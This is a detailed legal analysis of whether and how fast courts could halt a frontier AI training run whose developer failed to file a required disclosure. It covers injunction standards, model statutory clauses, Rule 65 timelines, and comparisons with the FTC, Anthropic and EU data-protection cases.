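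In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the agency had produced an environmental impact statement, and the dispute was over its quality. A federal board had authorized an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, and environmental groups and a Colorado county objected that it had not examined the effects closely enough, according to ELR's case summary, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Orrick's *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025) puts the statement's length at about 3,600 pages. The justices ruled 8–0 for the railway. They added that even a deficient statement does not necessarily require a court to cancel an approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project if the statement had contained more.

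Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, reads this either as a rule about harmless errors or as support for sending the matter back to the agency while the project goes ahead. Either reading helps a developer that filed an incomplete report. A developer that filed nothing is further from the facts of the railway case, since the board there had at least studied the project. But it could still use the same reasoning to argue that officials would have done nothing differently with the report. Under subsection (k) that is true, because the disclosure statement triggers no decision. The government could respond much more strongly if a law required notice of each run and let officials act on it.

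These cases are discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop an activity because a document is missing. The Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge, according to *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a Cato Institute article. Gwyn (2011), in *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, argued that the sonar and alfalfa decisions were removing the act's only means of enforcement, since a plaintiff who must prove likely harm needs the kind of information that the missing statement should have supplied. A regulator trying to halt an unreported training run has the same difficulty.

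Still, a judge would probably be more willing to grant an injunction under the FRONTIER Act than under NEPA. The NEPA plaintiffs were mostly private groups suing the government under a statute that has no injunction clause and forbids no project. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would be suing a private company over training that the statute forbids, and the statute expressly provides for injunctions. The judge could still refuse, though, under the Vieques case.

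### Proving the violation on day 40

In the example, the government would first have to show it was likely to win. Its own files would show that it had received no disclosure statement. It would also have to prove that the company is a large frontier developer. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines this as a company with gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Public accounts or financing documents would usually confirm whether the company meets both thresholds.

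The size of the run is harder to prove. The estimate of 1.4×10^26 operations by day 40 assumes that the chips run at about 40 percent of their rated peak, and the developer could answer that its software was less efficient. The run would still be below 10^26 operations on day 40 if its 100,000 chips averaged less than about 2.9×10^14 operations a second each, or 29 percent of the peak. That rate is low for an experienced developer but not impossible. If the government knew only the number of chips and the electricity the building used, a judge might not find its showing clear enough. The developer's training logs contain exact figures, so it would help the government to request an order to produce them in the same motion.

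The estimate would be harder to dispute by the time of a hearing, because the run would have used more computing power. For the run to still be below the threshold on day 50, the chips would have to have averaged less than about 2.3×10^14 operations a second. But waiting would also let the developer complete more of the run that the government wants to stop.

### Whether a missing report causes irreparable harm

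The argument that an unreported training run causes irreparable harm is that officials lose the chance to act during training. They can examine a finished model on day 100, but they can't go back to day 41 and ask the developer to test a checkpoint before its staff use it, or to secure the weights before the model becomes worth stealing. A fine collected later doesn't restore those chances. If a reporting law is meant to let officials watch while a model is being built, that benefit is lost once training ends.

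Labor law offers some support. A union drive can collapse while the Labor Board considers a case, and several appeals courts have treated this as irreparable harm because it weakens the Board's power to fix the problem. OnLabor's *It's Deja Vu at the Supreme Court* points out that Starbucks wanted the justices to reject that reasoning and that they did not decide the question. The government could argue that an unreported run weakens an AI regulator's powers in the same way, by finishing before the regulator can use them.

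Government lawyers might also cite *Maryland v. King* (2012), in which Chief Justice Roberts, acting alone on an emergency application, wrote that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court blocks it from enforcing its statutes. They could argue that a company that ignores a statute causes the same kind of injury. That argument is too broad, because if every violation were irreparable harm in itself, the government would never have to prove harm separately, and the Vieques and Starbucks cases would have been decided the other way.

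The developer can answer that a late report fixes most of the problem. It could file on day 45 and give officials the same facts they would have had on day 1. If it has kept its checkpoints, officials could even ask it to test the version from day 20. No order can restore oversight of the first 40 days. An injunction can protect only the oversight of the remaining 50 days, and an order to file the report would do that about as well as an order to halt training.

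Courts that have found irreparable harm from missing information have usually ordered its disclosure. In 2006, for example, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked a federal court in Washington to speed up the release of records on warrantless surveillance while the public was debating the program. The judge agreed that a delay could cause irreparable harm and ordered the Justice Department to process the request within 20 days, but he didn't suspend the surveillance. The order fit the harm well because the injury was late information and prompt disclosure ended it. By the same reasoning, a judge who accepted that a missing AI report causes irreparable harm could order the report without halting the training run.

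The government's case in the example is weaker still because the missing disclosure statement covers only company details, such as office addresses, and officials could use almost none of it to oversee the run. It would be hard to persuade a judge that its absence causes irreparable harm. The case would be stronger if the missing document were a safety protocol of the sort required by California's vetoed SB 1047, because a protocol commits the developer to tests and shutdown conditions while they can still affect the model. A protocol that arrives on day 90 is too late to have much effect.

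The government would most naturally argue that the model might be dangerous. The harm would then be irreparable in the ordinary sense, since nobody can undo mass casualties or recall stolen weights. But *Winter* requires likely harm, so the government would need evidence, and it would have little beyond suspicion about an unreported model. The argument would also give the developer grounds to attack the suit itself, because section 8 of the FRONTIER Act reserves restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk for the bill's emergency orders.

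The government has a much stronger argument for a halt once a developer has disobeyed a filing injunction, because the less drastic remedy has failed and a late filing is no longer a realistic cure. A developer that can't or won't describe its run when a court orders it to also gives the judge some reason to suspect it is hiding something. The government would therefore do better to ask first for a filing injunction with a short deadline, then seek a halt if the developer misses it.

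### The developer's losses

On the balance of hardships, the developer would argue that a halt would cost it $4.8 million a day in idle chips. It could add that this is 480 times the bill's penalty of $10,000 a day for training without a disclosure statement, and that a judge should not impose a far larger burden than Congress chose for the same violation.

The government would reply that the developer caused the loss and can end it. The law had covered the company in the example for a long time, and the company started training anyway. Courts often discount self-inflicted harm. In *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), a NEPA case about a Utah highway, a federal appeals court gave less weight to the costs of delay because state officials were largely responsible for them, having signed contracts before the environmental review was complete. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), another appeals court refused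 to protect a computer maker from losses tied to its copying of Apple's software, since a knowing infringer could otherwise defend its business by pointing to how much it had invested in the infringement.

The rule has limits. The appeals court in the sonar case noted that the Navy had known of its duties under NEPA since it first planned the exercises, but the Supreme Court still gave great weight to the burden on the Navy. That burden was on national defense, however, and a private company's lost time would probably count for less. A judge would also distinguish a developer that hid its run from one whose statement lapsed because an employee forgot to renew it. Some losses may also fall on people who did nothing wrong, such as customers who share the cluster.

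How long the loss lasts depends on what the developer must do to get the halt lifted. If it only had to complete the disclosure statement, the loss would be small, and the developer could hardly claim that the halt had ruined it. If it had to write a safety protocol from scratch and needed three weeks, the loss would be about $101 million. A halt is therefore expensive when the missing documents are the ones most worth enforcing. A judge might limit the loss by letting the developer resume training once it had filed an adequate first version of the missing document.

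### The public interest

When the federal government sues, its interest and the public interest largely merge. The Attorney General would argue that Congress already decided where the public interest lies when it forbade large developers to train without a statement. Judges can't overrule that choice just because they think reporting is unimportant. In *Starbucks*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented in part, quoted an earlier case for the rule that a court cannot ignore the judgment of Congress, "deliberately expressed in legislation." But Congress also left the remedy to the judge's discretion, so the judge must still decide whether to stop the run immediately.

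A developer would argue that delay harms the public, for instance by holding back a model useful in medicine or by letting foreign rivals catch up. Such a general claim is weak when the company could restart training by filing a form, but much stronger if military officials support it. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court deferred to senior officers' sworn statements about how the restrictions would affect naval training, and a developer with defense contracts might get similar statements about its model.

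This would be a particular problem for a state attorney general suing under the federal bill, because the U.S. Attorney General may intervene in the suit and be heard on any issue. If the Justice Department told the judge that stopping the run would damage national security, the state would probably lose on the public interest even if it had proved everything else.

Under the four factors, the government would probably win an injunction on day 40 ordering the developer to file the missing statement. It probably wouldn't win a halt to training, because the statement would contain so little information and the developer could supply it so quickly. A halt would be more likely if the law required a report on the model itself, and more likely still if the developer had already ignored an order to file.

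### Two injunction clauses in one bill

The FRONTIER Act makes an injunction easier to get under section 8 than under section 4. Section 4(j)(2) only lets the Attorney General sue "for an injunction ensuring compliance". Under section 8(m)(2), if the Attorney General shows that someone has disobeyed an emergency order, or will soon do so, the judge "shall issue" an injunction or some other order that compels obedience. The subsection expressly removes the need to show irreparable harm or to show that other remedies, such as fines, are inadequate.

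The contrast hurts the government in a reporting case. Courts usually assume that when Congress includes words in one part of a law and omits them from another, it does so on purpose. A judge comparing the two sections would conclude that the drafters wanted the ordinary test to apply to missing reports. The Starbucks decision would lead to the same result even if section 8 didn't exist.

Section 8's clause would very probably count as the clear command that the Supreme Court requires, at least on irreparable harm. A developer could still argue that the judge may choose something milder than an injunction, because Section 8 also contains the phrase "other order." In *Starbucks*, Jackson argued that the majority had misdescribed the department-store case. She explained that the words "shall be granted" had failed to bind the judge there partly because the price-control act also let the judge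 issue some "other order" instead. But Section 8's other order must be one "requiring compliance," so the judge could choose its form and would still have to make the developer obey.

The clause also doesn't mention the balance of hardships or the public interest. A developer might argue that these two factors still apply, since Congress removed only what it named. But "shall issue" suggests they don't, and most judges would probably find it awkward to refuse an order that the statute requires them to issue. Adding a sentence that rules out balancing the hardships would resolve the question.

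### Three ways to write the clause

A legislature that wants courts to be able to stop unreported runs can choose how much of the test to leave in place. The simplest clause is silent on the standard:

> The Attorney General may sue for an injunction to prevent or end a violation of this section.

A federal court would read this as it would read subsection (j)(2) and apply all four factors. In the example, the court would likely order the developer to file. The silence lets judges treat a careless developer differently from a secretive one, but the government would have to prove that not having the information causes harm, without having seen that information.

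A clause that presumes harm would relieve the government of that burden at the start:

> If the Attorney General shows that a developer is probably training a frontier model without the notice this section requires, the court shall presume irreparable harm unless the developer proves otherwise.

Congress wrote a similar presumption into trademark law in 2020, and the U.S. Supreme Court cited it as an example of language that changes the ordinary test. In *Nichino America v. Valent USA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the trademark presumption requires a defendant only to produce some evidence that harm is unlikely. The plaintiff must then prove that harm is likely, as it would without the presumption. The plaintiff in that case had shown probable infringement and still lost. Within a day, an AI developer could probably produce an expert's statement that its model was harmless. The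 last four words of the model clause matter because a clause that makes the developer *prove* the absence of harm is harder to defeat this way.

Even so, the developer could try to rebut the presumption by filing the notice late, and the judge would weigh hardship and the public interest. In the example, this clause would make a short halt plausible if the missing notice was supposed to describe the run. If it was supposed to describe only the company, a short halt would remain unlikely.

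The third clause would take the choice away from the judge:

> If the Attorney General shows that a developer is probably training a frontier model without the notice this section requires, the court shall order it to stop training until it files the notice. The court shall not require proof of irreparable harm, weigh hardship to the developer or substitute a different order.

A court would probably follow this, as the Supreme Court followed the Endangered Species Act in the dam case. The word "probably" in the first line fills a gap in section 8, which calls for a showing that a person "has violated" an order. A developer might argue that this requires proof at trial, which in a reporting case could come months after the run had ended.

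Judges would still have some discretion under a mandatory clause. They might interpret "frontier model" narrowly to avoid stopping a run over a trivial lapse. An appeals court could also suspend the order during an appeal, since such stays have their own discretionary test, unless the legislature restricted them as well. Attaching the mandatory clause to subsection (k) as written would encourage judges to strain the definition of a violation, because it would otherwise require them to stop 100,000 chips over an unpaid fee.

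The presumption is the better choice for a first reporting law if the notice describes the run. It addresses the government's main difficulty, proving harm without information, and lets a judge spare a developer that made an honest mistake. A mandatory halt makes more sense for a developer that has already disobeyed an order to file, because the judge then has less to weigh.

### *Trump v. CASA* and the power of Congress

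A developer might argue that a Supreme Court decision prevents Congress from enacting the stronger clauses. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Court held 6–3 that federal courts probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which forbid the government to apply a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The case arose from orders blocking President Trump's restrictions on birthright citizenship. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of equitable remedies that English courts granted at the time, and that universal injunctions had no counterpart among them.

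Trump v. CASA doesn't limit Congress here. The majority was interpreting the Judiciary Act of 1789, and Congress can give courts more power in a new statute. The majority expressly left open whether the Constitution forbids universal injunctions. An order against an unreported run isn't universal anyway, because it requires one defendant to stop one activity at the request of a government that the new statute authorizes to sue. The majority also accepted that a court may give a plaintiff complete relief even when that benefits people outside the case.

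CASA would be more relevant if a judge's order reached beyond the parties, for example by requiring every developer in the country to stop training until it had filed. Nothing in subsection (j)(2) suggests a judge could do that. The dam case is better evidence of what Congress can do, because the Supreme Court accepted in it that a statute can settle the balance of hardships in advance.

### State courts

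A state attorney general may find it easier to get an injunction in state court. The leading California case is *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county accused a waste company of accepting hazardous waste that its land-use permit didn't allow. The California Supreme Court held that if a law specifically provides for injunctions and a public body shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the potential harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, in which case the judge compares the actual harms to both sides.

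SB 1047 had an express injunction clause, so this presumption would have applied to a developer that began training without a safety protocol. The developer would have tried to rebut it by citing the $4.8 million a day that a halt would cost. But in 2020 a California appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction requiring Uber and Lyft to stop misclassifying their drivers as contractors, and gave little weight to the companies' cost of complying with the law. A judge following that case might well have ordered a halt, particularly if the developer could write the protocol quickly.

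The presumption would help the state less under SB 53, the law California actually passed. The state could use it in a suit under the Unfair Competition Law for an order to publish a missing report. But SB 53 provides no ground for stopping a training run, and the presumption couldn't supply one.

New York's courts are also more favorable to public enforcers than federal courts. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), the state's highest court held that the Attorney General doesn't have to show irreparable harm to get a permanent injunction under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, the general statute against repeated or persistent illegality in business. That case concerned fraud, and a judge might hesitate to apply the rule to halting a training run over a missing disclosure statement, especially at a preliminary stage. But the state would at least avoid having to prove irreparable harm, the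 issue on which the federal government is most likely to lose.

### Who pays if the order was a mistake

A private plaintiff that gets a TRO or preliminary injunction in federal court normally has to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies, so the Justice Department can ask for a halt without first setting aside tens of millions of dollars. California also exempts public bodies from the bond requirement in its own courts.

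The developer therefore bears the cost of a judge's error. Suppose a court halts the example run for 14 days under a TRO, then finds that the chips were slower than the government estimated, so the run had not reached 10^26 operations. The developer would have lost $67.2 million in idle chip time. Without a bond, it generally couldn't recover any of that, because federal law gives a wrongly enjoined party no separate claim for damages.

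The federal exemption doesn't cover states. A state attorney general who sued in federal court under the FRONTIER Act could face a demand for a bond of that size. Judges have wide latitude to set a low amount or none, though, and often do for public plaintiffs. Congress could extend the exemption to the states with one sentence of legislation. It could also let a wrongly halted developer claim its proven idle costs from the government, which would make judges less reluctant to order a short halt on incomplete evidence.

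## How fast courts act compared with how long a training run lasts

A judge can halt an unreported run only while it is still going. In the example, the agency learns of the run on day 40, so it has 50 days to prepare a case and get an order into effect. American courts have granted some emergency orders within two days of a request and taken more than nine months over others.

### How long training runs last

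Few leading developers publish the length of their training runs, and the most detailed public figures date from 2024. Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models covered a 54-day stretch of training on up to 16,384 chips. Meta disclosed that the largest model took 31 million chip-hours, which would be about 78 days if all 16,384 chips ran continuously. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported finishing the main phase of training its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 chips.

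Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. The estimate is based on 38 models that each ranked among the five largest by computation when they came out. If that trend has held, a run comparable to a 90-day run in early 2024 would take about eight months at the end of 2026. The example run would therefore be short for a developer at the frontier.

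Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer that starts early is committed to older chips and methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and the effective computation it can get per day grows at a continuous rate *g* each year. If it starts *L* years before that date, its total effective computation is proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's central estimates are that training methods improve threefold a year and that chip performance for the same price improves 1.35-fold a year.

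- *g* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 per year
- *L* = 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's central estimate is that training runs will reach this limit in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress would lower the limit. If methods improved sixfold a year, the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, the best length for a run would be about 5.7 months.

Longer training runs give courts more time to act, but larger clusters can shorten a run. The largest data center listed in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed per chip assumed in the example, it would pass 10^26 operations in less than two days and complete the example run in six. Developers have mostly used extra capacity to train bigger models, but one that expected a lawsuit could use it to finish sooner.

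### Training before and after the main run

The 90 days in the example cover only the main phase of training. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release before they start the final run. An agency that sees a full data center from outside can't easily tell which of these is going on.

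Training also continues after the main phase. DeepSeek made a reasoning model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to its finished V3 base model. The reinforcement learning took about 198 hours on 512 chips. Developers also update models after release, often starting from the previous version's weights. Because California counts these later stages toward the same compute total, a model's training may have no clear legal end date.

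Even an order issued on day 95 could matter, because it could forbid the reinforcement learning that would make the model more useful. But a developer could start and finish an eight-day stage before the judge heard the case. An order that covered only the run the agency discovered would not stop either stage.

### The steps to an order under Rule 65

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs both TROs and preliminary injunctions (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies*). Suppose the government in the example asks for a TRO and gets it on day 43.

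The government would first have to decide whether to warn the developer. To get a temporary restraining order (TRO) without notice, it must submit sworn facts about irreparable harm, and its lawyer must certify any efforts to give notice and explain why the court shouldn't require it. A large AI company can have lawyers on a video call within hours, so the government would need a specific reason for secrecy, such as evidence that staff would delete the training logs or copy the weights elsewhere. Without one, the judge would probably hear both sides first, which might add a day or two.

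A TRO issued without notice on day 43 would expire by day 57, or by day 71 if the judge extended it. The court would have to hold the preliminary-injunction hearing as early as possible, ahead of almost everything else on its calendar. If the government wasn't ready to proceed then, the judge would have to dissolve the order. The developer could also ask the judge to lift or change the order after giving the government two days' notice, or less if the judge allowed it, so the two sides might be arguing about the halt by day 46.

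The rule's text sets the 14-day limit only for orders issued without notice, but the government can't keep a TRO going indefinitely by giving notice. In *H-D Michigan v. Hellenic Duty Free Shops* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a TRO kept in force beyond 28 days without the other side's consent becomes in effect an appealable preliminary injunction.

The government would therefore need a preliminary injunction by about day 71. If the judge refused one that day, the developer could resume from the day 43 checkpoint, train for the remaining 47 days, and finish on day 118 instead of day 90. The idle chips would have cost it about $134 million. A TRO only delays the run unless a longer order replaces it or the developer gives up.

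Rule 65 lets the judge combine the preliminary-injunction hearing with the trial and decide the whole case at once, which could save time. This would suit a case in which the only disputes were whether the developer had filed a report and how large its training run was, though the developer would still need time to prepare its evidence.

Either side could appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, whereas parties usually can't appeal a TRO. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the injunction, so the developer would have to ask for a stay, normally from the trial judge first and then from the appeals court, which would consider the developer's chance of winning and the harm to each side. Appeals courts sometimes grant a short administrative stay while they review the request. A seven-day stay would let the example run perform another 2.4×10^25 operations, about a quarter of the legal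 threshold.

### How long federal agencies have waited for orders

The FTC regularly seeks emergency orders against suspected fraud. On October 29, 2018, it asked a federal court in Florida to stop Simple Health Plans, which it accused of selling worthless health coverage. Two days later, the judge issued a TRO without notice to the company, froze its assets and put a receiver in charge. On May 14, 2019, the judge issued a preliminary injunction, 197 days after the FTC filed the case.

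That TRO came quickly partly because the FTC had investigated the company before it sued. The FTC also had a reason to keep the lawsuit secret, since a suspected fraudster who learns of one can move the money. An AI agency that had learned of a run only three days earlier would have much less evidence, unless it had heard about the run from an employee with access to the logs.

Merger cases tend to take longer. The FTC sued on June 12, 2023 to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard, and the next day a judge in California temporarily barred the companies from closing the deal. After a five-day hearing, she refused a preliminary injunction on July 10, 28 days after the FTC sued. In 2024, the FTC waited 184 days for an injunction against Tapestry's purchase of the fashion company Capri, and 288 days for one against Kroger's purchase of the supermarket chain Albertsons.

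These are individual cases, not averages, and the two slowest are misleading guides to AI. Companies in merger cases often agree not to close the deal until the judge has ruled, so the judge can take months without making the case pointless. A developer might make a similar promise to stop training, but at $4.8 million a day it would have a strong reason not to. If it kept training, the judge would be under pressure to rule within weeks.

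### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

A recent case shows how quickly a court can move from a complaint to a preliminary injunction, although in this one the AI company sued the government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Secretary of Defense responded on February 27 by designating the company a supply-chain risk and barring military contractors from doing business with it.

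According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 and requested a temporary restraining order the same day, filing six sworn declarations and 27 exhibits. Judge Rita Lin held a 21-minute video conference the next day and scheduled a preliminary-injunction hearing for March 24. The government filed its opposition on March 17, and Anthropic replied on March 20.

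The hearing lasted 95 minutes, as PPC Land reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic over AI safety stance* (2026). Judge Lin still wanted another declaration from Anthropic by that evening and a response from the government by the next evening. She granted the injunction on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but suspended it for seven days so the government could seek emergency relief. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026) reported the government's notice of appeal on April 2, the day the suspension was due to end. The wait from lawsuit to effective order was therefore at least 24 days.

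The San Francisco case took 171 days to reach final judgment, with Judge Lin ruling for Anthropic on August 27. But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the company's challenge in a parallel case, and the government's appeal in the San Francisco case was still open in October. A training run can easily finish while courts disagree like this.

A reporting case might go faster than Anthropic's because the government's own files would show that a statement was missing, and the main legal question could be short. It might go slower because an AI agency might have to prove the size of a secret run while the developer held the logs. In Anthropic's case, much of the evidence was already public, including social media posts by the President and the Secretary of Defense. Seventeen days is a reasonable estimate for an urgent, well-prepared case, though a judge could easily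 need longer.

### Attempts to stop AI training in other countries

Regulators and consumer groups abroad have used data-protection law to try to stop AI training. Their cases concern the use of personal data, not missing reports, but they show how fast courts and agencies can respond once someone objects to training.

#### Ireland and X

The social media company X began processing its European users' public posts on May 7, 2024 to train its AI model, Grok. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's main privacy regulator in the European Union, discussed the training with the company at length. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the regulator told the court that X had refused to stop, or to postpone the next version of Grok.

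Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the Irish High Court in early August, using a power to seek an order suspending data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. X agreed on August 8 to suspend its use of the data it had processed between May 7 and August 1. The Irish Times' *X stopped using EU user data to train its AI tool* (2024) reported that the agreement came only days after the regulator went to court. The commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) noted that no lead European privacy regulator had taken such action before.

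X's promise was an undertaking to the court, so the judge never had to issue the suspension order the regulator had asked for. But she accepted that the case was urgent. In remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) published when the case ended, she pointed out that X had introduced its stronger privacy measures months after the processing began, and was by then using the data for training.

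Although the court stage was fast, the undertaking came 93 days after the processing began. On the same timetable, the agency in the example would get its undertaking three days after the run ended.

#### Brazil and Meta

Brazil's data-protection authority acted much faster against Meta and didn't need a court. Meta's new privacy policy allowed it to train AI on Brazilian users' public information starting on June 26, 2024. On July 2, six days later, the authority ordered an immediate suspension. Meta would be fined 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*.

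According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the authority upheld its order on July 10. But it gave Meta more time to certify that it had stopped, because it accepted that confirming a full suspension within five working days was "technically unfeasible". It didn't publish the reasons. The authority lifted the suspension on August 30, except for data about minors, after Meta offered clearer notices and an easier way to opt out.

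Brazil's authority acted quickly partly because Meta had stated its plans in a public policy, so the authority didn't have to discover a hidden training run or estimate its size. Certifying compliance might be easier in the example, though, because an engineer can stop a training job much more quickly than a company can trace one country's data through all its systems.

#### Germany and Meta

In Germany, the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia went to court before Meta's training had started. Meta announced on April 14, 2025 that it would soon train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, and later set May 27 as the start date. The association sent a warning letter on April 30 and applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne on May 12, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court held a hearing on May 22 and refused the injunction the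 next day, 11 days after the application.

After the limited review that urgent cases allow, the judges concluded that the training would be lawful. The urgent decision could not be appealed, according to the German market-news report *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*. Meta started training on May 27 as planned.

Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, argues that the court reached its decision too hastily. She reports that it gave too much weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had issued, without legal reasoning, the night before the hearing. It also relied on informal statements from a Meta manager as if he had formally affirmed them. Her account of the six-hour hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the consumer association's side, so it isn't a neutral record. But the court itself acknowledged a related problem, that it couldn't refer questions to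 the European Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

At the hearing, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner said he would start his own urgent procedure against Meta. He dropped the plan on May 27, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position. A government that rushes into court with weak evidence may therefore lose the injunction and also discourage other regulators from acting.

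A second German case failed because the applicant waited. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied for an injunction on June 27, a month after Meta's training began. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application 46 days later, on August 12, without deciding whether the training was lawful. It held that the matter was no longer urgent because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April and could have applied before the training began on May 27.

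American judges don't follow the German rule, but they may also treat a long, unexplained delay as a sign that the harm isn't urgent. In the example, the government could explain its delay by saying that it learned of the run only on day 40. The delay would be harder to explain if an official had received a credible tip on day 10. Waiting for a better estimate of the run's size is sometimes sensible, but each extra week weakens the government's claim that it can't wait for trial.

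### The share of a run that an order can catch

The share of the planned training that remains when an order takes effect is

> share of run caught = (run length − detection day − time to order) ÷ run length

The time to order is the time from detection until the order takes effect, including the agency's preparation and any stay. If the result is negative, the run ends before the order takes effect, and the share is zero. If the government learns of the run before it starts, the detection day is negative, and the share can reach 100 percent.

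In the example, the 90-day run is detected on day 40. A TRO that takes effect three days later would stop it with 47 days left, or 52 percent of its length. An order that took 66 days would come on day 106, after the run had ended. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a federal court in California took about that long, from late December 2025 to early March 2026, to refuse xAI's request to block a state disclosure law.

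The table uses the times from the other cases for the example. It optimistically assumes that the agency applies to the court on the day it learns of the run. The table includes refusals because the result in each case doesn't affect the calculation.

| Timing taken from | Type of decision | Days to decision | Share of example run caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC against Simple Health | Court order (TRO) | 2 | 53% |
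| Brazil's regulator against Meta | Regulator's order | 6, from the start of the policy | 49% |
| Cologne court, Meta | Court refusal | 11 | 43% |
| Anthropic against the Pentagon | Court order (preliminary injunction) | 17 | 37% |
| The same, with the seven-day stay | Court order (preliminary injunction) | 24 | 29% |
| FTC against Microsoft | Court refusal | 28 | 24% |
| Schleswig court, Meta | Court refusal | 46 | 4% |
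| FTC against Tapestry | Court order (preliminary injunction) | 184 | 0% |
| FTC against Kroger | Court order (preliminary injunction) | 288 | 0% |

Saving a day in detection helps as much as saving a day in court, but detection often matters more because there is more time to save. If the agency learns of a run on day 40, cutting the court's time from 17 days to 3 raises the share caught from 37 to 52 percent, and an immediate ruling would raise it only to 56 percent. If the agency found the run on day 10 and the court still took 17 days, the share would be 70 percent.

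Reporting laws are hard to enforce against a hidden run because the company files nothing that would alert the agency. Officials would have to learn of the run from another source, such as an employee, an electricity supplier or the owner of a rented data center. Requiring large data centers to file their own reports on big customers would probably do more to make halts possible than creating a special fast court procedure. The reporting requirement would help least when the developer owns the data center.

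Late detection and slow courts matter less when a training run is longer. If a 258-day run, about Epoch AI's estimated limit of 8.6 months, were detected on day 40 and a court ordered a halt 66 days later, 59 percent of the run would still remain. A court could halt an eight-day reinforcement-learning stage before it finished only if detection and the order together took less than eight days.

The formula measures how much training remains, not how much danger an order prevents. By day 43, the example run has already used about 1.5×10^26 operations. A halt that day would leave the developer with a frontier model, since the saved checkpoint would be above the legal threshold and staff could use it. The order would hold back a stronger model trained with about 2.1 times as much computation. Computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so that difference equals about five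 and a half months of growth.

To stop the run before it passed 10^26 operations, an order would have to take effect before late on day 29. The agency would need to find the run by day 25 if a TRO took three days to obtain, or by day 11 if an injunction took 17 days. The government would also have to persuade the judge that the law covers a run that hasn't yet crossed the threshold, which the wording of the FRONTIER Act leaves open.

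### After training has ended

If no order has taken effect by day 90, a request to stop the run is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide about it. The rest of the case can continue, because the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Chafin v. Chafin* (2013) that a case becomes moot only when a court can't give the winning side any effective relief. A judge could still impose civil penalties for the 90 days of unlawful training or order the developer to file the missing report.

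The statute determines whether the judge could also stop the use of the finished model. Subsection (k) of the FRONTIER Act covers both training and operating a frontier model. A developer that used the model on day 100 without a disclosure statement would still be breaking the law, so the government could ask for an order against further use. If a statute forbade only training without notice, a court would have much less basis for stopping later use. A legislature could give courts that basis by copying the Toxic Substances Control Act's rule on chemicals made without notice.

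Courts make an exception to mootness when the challenged conduct ends too soon to be fully litigated and the same party can reasonably be expected to face it again. A 90-day run would easily meet the first condition, since the Supreme Court held in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) that even two years was too short. The second would be harder to meet if the developer had since filed its statement. The exception would at most let a court decide whether the run had been unlawful, which would help the government in the next case.

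The government could also ask for an injunction covering the developer's future runs. Under *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), it would have to show a real danger that the developer would break the law again. A developer that had hidden one run and was preparing another would be a good candidate for such an order, unlike one that had missed a renewal by accident, then filed and apologized.

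A court order that comes late can restore less. Lin (2026) wrote that the order against the Pentagon "restores the status quo" from before the government's actions against Anthropic. A judge who ruled on day 100 could forbid the use of a finished model, but couldn't give officials back the chance to watch its training. The court in Cologne recognized a similar limit, since removing information from a trained model is difficult. It accepted Meta's answer that the information would fade if the company left it out of later training.

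The Irish case ended on September 4, 2024, when X made its undertaking permanent and told the court that it had already deleted the data, so the judge struck out the case with no further order. The undertaking didn't require X to delete any model already trained on the data. Grok-2, the next version, had come out on August 13, five days after X's first promise to the court.

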